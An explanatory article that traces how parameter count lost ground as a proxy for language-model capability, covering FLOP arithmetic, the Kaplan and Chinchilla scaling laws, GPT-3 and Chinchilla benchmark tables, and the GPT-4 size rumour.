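# The decline of parameter count as a proxy for AI capability

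## What a parameter count is and what a proxy must do

The parameter count of an AI model is the number of adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets these numbers, also called weights, and a finished model consists of little else. For several years the press, developers and lawmakers used the count as a proxy for capability, meaning what a model can do, as shown by its results on tasks. A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.) introduced the language model GPT-3 by its size of 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Lawmakers and researchers now rely much less on parameter count and have turned to other numbers, chiefly the amount of computation used in training.

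### Counting the parameters of GPT-3

GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 12,288 for GPT-3. The list passes through 96 layers in turn, and each layer multiplies it by large grids of parameters.

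The size of those grids follows from the width. One part of each layer, attention, draws in information from earlier tokens and has four grids of width × width. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. It has two grids, which stretch the list to four times its length and shrink it back, so each holds 4 × width² parameters. Together that makes 12 × width² per layer, and for the whole model:

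parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

Nearly all the remaining parameters are embeddings, a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and one for each position in the text. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used and GPT-3's 2,048 positions, the table adds 0.64 billion parameters. This brings the total to 174.6 billion, the figure in the appendix where Brown and colleagues calculate their training compute.

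Even this simple count depends on a convention. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their model sizes, while the later and equally influential Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attempts to bring the two sets of results together. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3, where embeddings make up 0.4% of the total. But the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has 125 million parameters with embeddings and about 85 million without them.

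### Training and loss

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. For each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) defines it in bits, as the average over all tokens of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A correct token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one given a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old standard test text, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about twenty equally likely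 continuations.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

### How much computation a model takes

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measure a total amount of computation, but people often confuse them with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed.

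Two rules connect parameters to computation in a dense model. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in training. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. A model in use needs only forward passes. Its inference compute, the computation it spends while answering, is therefore:

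inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

This applies to the tokens the model reads as well as to those it writes.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. That takes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results between layers. As Brown and colleagues explain, each set costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N to the original 2N, and over all tokens:

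training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Around 1,700 A100 chips could do that much in a week at full rated speed, though real training runs fall well short of that speed. After training, each token that GPT-3 reads or writes takes about 350 billion FLOP. Dividing training compute by inference compute per token shows that a dense model has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before its inference compute equals its training compute. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens.

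The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written for companies under the EU's AI Act, offer the training rule as one way to estimate training compute. One worked example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another is a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model took more computation because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

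Both rules are approximations. They omit the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of omitted to counted work is the text length divided by 12 times the model's width. For GPT-3, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, that is at most 1.4%. At the same width, a text of about 147,000 tokens would double the computation per token. (The Commission's footnote compares the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which looks like a slip, since practically every language model would then qualify.) The rules also need a different N for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

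There is also some disagreement about what to include in the total. If D covers only the pretraining text, 6ND leaves out post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving it out, arguing that scaling laws, the known relationships between computation and loss, describe pretraining. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

### Why capability needs a proxy

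The direct way to learn what a model can do is to test it, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can then compare models on the same questions. But a benchmark score depends on more than the model. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many, using the same parameters each time. Brown and colleagues also found that a bug had left some benchmark material in GPT-3's training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so they ran a separate analysis to estimate how far this had inflated the scores, and concluded that the effect was small for most benchmarks.

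Heim and Koessler also point out that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might bring it out. Thorough testing takes a lot of work, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A developer can pick favourable tests or deliberately make a model do badly. These problems have persisted, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

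Also, nobody can test a model before it exists, and forecasts of capability are unreliable. But a developer has to decide before training begins how much to spend and how tightly to guard the model against theft. A regulator who wants to hear about a powerful model in advance faces the same problem.

### Four tests of a proxy

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators. Four of them, adapted slightly, work as tests for any number used as a proxy for capability. The number should rank models correctly across different designs. It should be available early, ideally before training ends. Outsiders should be able to check it. And it should be hard to lower without lowering capability.

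A proxy for capability must above all rank models correctly, and a single family of models provides little evidence of whether it does. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens. With the number of tokens fixed, training compute rises with parameter count, so both measures rank the eight models identically, and no benchmark result from this family can show which is the better guide to capability. Comparing the two measures requires models that differ in design, data and the ratio of parameters to tokens. Even then, the link to capability is indirect. More compute tends to lower the loss, and a lower loss tends to go with better results on tasks, but neither relationship is exact. Researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of these tasks still larger models improved again.

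How early a proxy must be available depends on its use. A buyer can wait until the model is released, but people securing a model during training need the number sooner, because a thief may steal a half-trained model. A developer who has chosen the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D can estimate training compute as 6ND before training starts, but can measure the loss only as training proceeds.

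Outsiders can check some figures more precisely than others. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on records of more than 3,700 models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI grades its entries by how far off they might be, with ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. The best-documented entries should be right to within a factor of 3, the next grade to within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones to within a factor of 31. The European Commission expects developers, who can see their own records, to come within 30%. Companies that rent out chips can also help check training compute, since they can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

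The remaining test, resistance to manipulation, matters only once something depends on the number. Suppose a law imposes duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. A developer who wants to stay below it should have to accept a weaker model. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute meets this test as long as the model design and training method stay the same, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score with almost no loss of ability. They concede that training methods improve over time, so the same capability requires less compute, but they regard this as ordinary progress and not as evasion. Either way, models below the regulator's threshold become more capable.

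The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People with a stake in the number change what they do, which breaks the relationship that made the number informative. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had begun to use monetary statistics to guide policy. The popular wording came later. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly.

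In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within 8 minutes, and chief executives of services that failed could lose their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that inspectors found staff had "corrected" response times in around a third of the services, in some places leaving a spike at 8 minutes. The target still did some good, because the worst of the corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%.

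An outside check can catch falsified records, but a change of design is harder to deal with because the number stays accurate while its meaning changes. Until 1947 Britain taxed cars on a horsepower figure that officials calculated from the number and diameter of the cylinders, but not their length. Manufacturers responded with long, narrow cylinders, and engines improved in other ways that the formula did not account for. By 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve, a typical mid-size car, produced 44 horsepower, nearly four times its tax rating.

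## Why larger models were better models until 2022

From 2018 to 2022, a language model with more parameters was usually a better one. Adding parameters did improve models, and researchers at OpenAI measured the effect in 2020. But developers usually increased parameters, data and computation together, so people also credited parameter count with improvements that came from the other two.

### The scaling law of 2020

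Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. When data and training time were plentiful, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Under a power law, the same ratio of sizes gives the same ratio of losses. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A tenfold larger model has about 16% lower loss, whether it grows from one million parameters to ten million or from one hundred million to a billion. If the smaller model has a loss of 3 bits, the larger one has about 2.5, and perplexity drops from 8 to just under 6.

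Loss followed similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Each law applies only while the other quantities do not limit performance.

Other features of the design mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues kept the parameter count roughly fixed while changing the number of layers, the width and the arrangement of attention, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text also fell in parallel with loss on the kind of text the models had trained on. So for a transformer with enough training, the parameter count alone largely predicted its loss.

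A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as many tokens. (DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this ratio in 2022.) Because larger models learn more from each token, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it had learned all it could. Developers at the time usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping earlier would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

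"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data," but its formula for the combined effect of size and data implies that this depends on the starting size. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text, making the model ten times larger and cutting the text to a tenth lowers the predicted loss by 5%. For a model with a billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, the same change raises the predicted loss by about 8%, although this second case goes beyond the sizes the study tested.

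A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size could also reach the same loss as one of the ideal size with at most 20% more compute. Two models could therefore differ almost fourfold in parameters and perform equally well with similar amounts of compute. Even under the scaling law that supported using parameter count as a proxy for capability, small differences in size meant little.

Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the trends to go on forever. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so loss cannot reach zero. Their laws also contradict each other at very large scale, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text used in training. The contradiction begins at around 10¹² parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected their laws to fail there or earlier. They described that point as many orders of magnitude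 away, but four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had used more than a third of that compute.

No accepted theory explained why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict where the law will stop working.

### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown and colleagues trained the eight sizes of GPT-3 partly to test whether the trend would continue and whether lower loss would improve results on actual tasks. The loss kept falling with compute for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure from the predicted line. The table gives percentage scores on three of the benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. In TriviaQA the model answers factual questions, in HellaSwag it picks the right ending for a story or set of instructions, and in RTE it judges whether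 a statement follows from a passage.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 | 33.5 | 52.3 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 16.3 | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 26.5 | 51.3 | 46.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32.1 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 42.3 | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 51.6 | 67.3 | 49.5 |
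| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.5 | 71.3 | 60.6 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.9 |

TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores rise with each increase in model size. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may absorb more knowledge into their parameters, which would explain the steady rise on TriviaQA. On RTE, guessing gets about half the answers right, and most models smaller than the two largest do little better. RTE has only 277 questions, so differences of a few points between the smaller models are probably noise, but a reader could not have predicted from parameter count alone whether the model with 6.7 billion parameters would outscore the one with 350 million.

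Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, examples raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.6% to 1.7% and the largest model's from 14.6% to 29.9%. People also found it harder to distinguish the larger models' short news articles from those by journalists.

The most widely repeated result was an average score across 42 benchmarks, which rose steadily with the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, reprinted an adapted version of the result and introduced GPT-3 by its parameter count, 175 billion compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop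 on GPT-3 found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### What the parameter count was standing in for

Every GPT-3 model was trained on the same number of tokens, so parameters and training compute grew together, both by a factor of about 1,400 from the smallest model to the largest. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rising scores which of the two caused the improvement.

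Across the field, ranking models by parameters for a while gave roughly the same order as ranking them by compute, because larger models generally did not train on fewer tokens. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, observe that after 2020 researchers used a nearly fixed ratio of model size to dataset size. Under a fixed ratio, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute to train, so parameter count understates the difference in compute but still ranks the models correctly.

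Each new GPT model also had both more parameters and more training data. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1 and more than ten times as much data. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, up from 40. Descriptions of GPT-3 usually mentioned the increase in parameters, which was the larger of the two, first.

Parameter count became the public measure of a model, even though much of the improvement came from compute, partly because outsiders could find it out. Villalobos and colleagues note that even when a paper leaves out the total, it is usually straightforward to calculate from the model's design, whereas estimates of training compute are less certain. Size was also a rough sign of a developer's money and engineering skill. Without special techniques, a single chip of the time could hold a model of only 1 or 2 billion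 parameters during training, and one machine with 8 or 16 chips could hold about 20 billion. Beyond that, developers had to split the model across machines, which took considerable expertise.

Parameter count failed as a proxy when models were trained on different amounts of data. RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, has 355 million parameters but was trained on some 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Brown and colleagues calculated that its training took 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost as much as the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is more than seven times larger. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, took about 40% more compute than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

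### The parameter race

The best-known models of the period grew as follows.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion (mixture-of-experts) |
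| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

In 2019, OpenAI began using parameter count as a proxy for danger as well as ability. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse, releasing a much smaller version instead. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, which it judged to carry a higher risk of misuse than the 117-million version but a substantially lower risk than the full model. By August, MIT Technology Review reported, it had released a version half the size of the full one. OpenAI also considered other factors, such as how easily others could reproduce each version.

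Synced reported the full model's release in November under the headline *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other developers had released larger language models since August, but it went ahead with the last planned release to give the community a complete example of a staged release.

Villalobos and colleagues found that model size in a dataset of 238 notable AI models doubled about every 39 months until 2018, then about every 4 months from 2018 to 2022, if a single trend describes the later years. The dataset had many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between. One explanation they favour is that developers who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly built models at least as large. They are not confident that this fully explains the gap, since the extra engineering needed to go past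 20 billion parameters may also have discouraged medium-sized models. They found no clear growth over time among the models above the gap.

By 2021, total parameter counts were no longer comparable across models. Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, which news reports emphasized. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, like Google's Switch Transformer earlier that year, so it used only a fraction of its parameters to process each token. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes its model as the largest "monolithic" transformer language model at the time, a term that excludes mixture-of-experts models. Google's PaLM was then less than 2% larger, with 540 billion parameters according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024).

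The race also produced a rumour that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. In August 2021 the magazine Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, giving that figure, which he attributed to conversations with OpenAI. Around the end of 2022 it spread on social media as a picture of a small dot for GPT-3 beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed it in an interview in January 2023.

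The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was false, and simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on it. Repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have produced a model with about 20 trillion parameters. A dense model with 100 trillion, trained on no more text than GPT-3, would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 500 times the compute of GPT-3. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimates that running a model of that size would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens even on the chips of 2024, when OpenAI charged $60 per million for the original GPT-4. Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters.

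People believed the rumour because growth in parameters had come to look like a law of progress. Romero (2023) mentions in *Size Doesn't Matter* having seen the trend called a Moore's law for large language models, by analogy with the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

### Early counterexamples

There were signs from the start that parameter count could mislead, many of them in the GPT-3 paper. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 78.1%, against 68.0% for Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Much of that gap came from the prompt. Brown and colleagues presented the task as filling in a blank and supplied examples, which made it clear that the answer was a single word. Without examples, the smaller model scored 67.1%, still nearly matching a model six times its size.

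Specialised training could make up for a much larger difference in parameter count. T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5% on Natural Questions after fine-tuning on that benchmark, and 36.6% with additional pretraining designed for question answering. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with sixteen times as many parameters. On StoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending to a five-sentence story, GPT-3 scored 87.7% and a fine-tuned model based on Google's BERT scored 91.8%. The larger version of BERT has only about 350 million parameters.

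These comparisons are not quite fair to GPT-3, which was not trained on the benchmarks and whose appeal was that it could attempt many tasks without such training. It also beat the fine-tuned T5 on TriviaQA by more than ten points. Still, the cases show that parameter count worked best as a proxy between models that developers had trained and tested in the same way. A buyer who needed one task done well could often do better with a small model.

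On a few tasks, larger models did worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, identified several. One was Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of whether it paid off. OpenAI's models got worse at this with scale until GPT-4, which reversed the trend.

### OpenAI stops publishing the number

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, broke with five years of practice by not disclosing the model's size. It also gives no figures for training compute, hardware or data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model released without a parameter count. The news site Semafor reported one trillion parameters, but nobody confirmed the figure.

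The report does contain a scaling law, but with compute in place of parameters. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C^b + c

to smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute C. The constant c stands for the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Shortly after training began, the curve gave an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss. A similar method, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the other models as fractions of it, so they support the law without revealing how much compute OpenAI used.

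This left outsiders to estimate GPT-4's size for themselves. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law to GPT-4's published loss and arrived at around 17 trillion parameters. Such a model would have needed some 28 trillion tokens, about 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt the estimate and suggests a mixture-of-experts design instead.

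OpenAI published exam results for GPT-4 instead of a parameter count. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the GPT models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and known limitations together.

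At an event at MIT in April 2023, Altman said there had been "way too much focus on parameter count," VentureBeat reported. According to Futurism, he compared this focus to the "gigahertz race in chips in the 1990s and 2000s", when manufacturers competed to advertise the highest clock speed. Clock speed is the number of cycles a chip completes per second, and it doesn't measure how much work the chip does in each cycle. Altman gave the example of smartphones. Hardly anyone knows the clock speed of the chip in their phone, though that chip is far more powerful than the processors of the gigahertz race.

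The comparison is a good one, though it also suited OpenAI, which had just stopped publishing its parameter counts. Altman thought parameter counts might well keep rising, and has since argued, according to The Decoder, that the data clearly support continued scaling. Some observers nevertheless took his remarks as an admission that scaling had run its course, partly because he also spoke of the end of an era of giant models, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. Another theory was that OpenAI was short of chips. Aidan Gomez, head of rival Cohere, rejected that explanation and told VentureBeat that the remarks reflected a technical finding of the past year: "we may have made models larger than necessary".

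## How more training data let smaller models win

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that the leading language models had far too many parameters for the amount of text used to train them (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens to learn how a developer should divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens.

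Developers at the time mostly followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and used extra compute to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on slightly fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, which beat Gopher on nearly every test.

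### The Chinchilla law

The study's formula for the loss of a language model after pretraining is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the measured losses of many models. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

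Adding parameters reduces only the term A/N^α. If that term is already small and B/D^β is still large, adding training text would help much more.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each, the longest 16 times the shortest. From these runs they found which size reached the lowest loss for any amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the larger models fewer tokens. Within each budget, loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses from all these runs and calculated the best split from its constants.

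The methods gave roughly similar results. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50 according to the training curves, 0.49 according to the valleys and 0.46 according to the formula. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays constant, at about 20 to 1.

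A model that follows this rule is compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the same compute between model size and training data would give a lower loss. By the estimate from the training curves, a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size needs 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end.

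| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| Natural Questions (64 examples) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag (no examples) | 80.8% | 79.2% |

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of them and worse in four. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and a group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best model would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early.

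The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and a slightly different mixture of the same text collection. These changes helped somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable training runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every benchmark with a quarter of the parameters.

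The formula shows where the advantage came from. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected its constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the predicted losses are:

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Gopher: 1.8172 + 482.01/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000

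Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.057. The net difference of 0.026 looks tiny because most of the loss is E, which training cannot reduce. The part that training can reduce is about 14% smaller for Chinchilla. Chinchilla used slightly more compute, but that explains little of this difference. If DeepMind had stopped training it at 1.2 trillion tokens, matching Gopher's compute under the 6ND rule, the predicted gap would still be 0.021.

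By the same numbers, Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by about 1% of α × A/N^α, and adding 1% more text lowers it by about 1% of β × B/D^β. Both increases require the same extra compute, so at the best split they should lower the loss equally. For Chinchilla they nearly do (by 0.00028 and 0.00027), but for Gopher, 1% more text would have lowered the loss 2.8 times as much as 1% more parameters. For GPT-3's compute, the optimum under the corrected formula is a model of about 53 billion parameters trained on roughly a trillion tokens.

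### What was wrong with the original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues had published different constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour, which gave them 245 of the 400 or more runs. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and used very little training text for the size of the model. Fitting the formula to the remaining 240 gave noticeably different constants, which matched the data much better.

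They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because the DeepMind researchers had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

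The early stop also explained why the paper's range for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was strangely narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

These mistakes did not affect the main conclusion. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the design of Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, so all three methods now agree. But 20 is still a rough figure. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40.

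### Why the 2020 estimate was different

It took another two years to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at such a different exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step of training. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for lowering it in every run, regardless of the run's length.

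Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by repeating the 2020 study and changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. With a close copy of the original method, they found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the large batches of text they used at each step.)

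The biggest correction was to count the computation in the model's last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the total computation by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The next problem was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For the smallest models, this was longer than the entire best training run, so these models needed more text than they should have. The best number of tokens therefore seemed to start high and grow slowly, and model size seemed to account for nearly all the growth. Shortening the warm-up for smaller models reduced the exponent to 0.60.

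Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 when they instead held the learning rate constant after the warm-up and tuned the learning rate, batch size and another optimizer setting for each model size.

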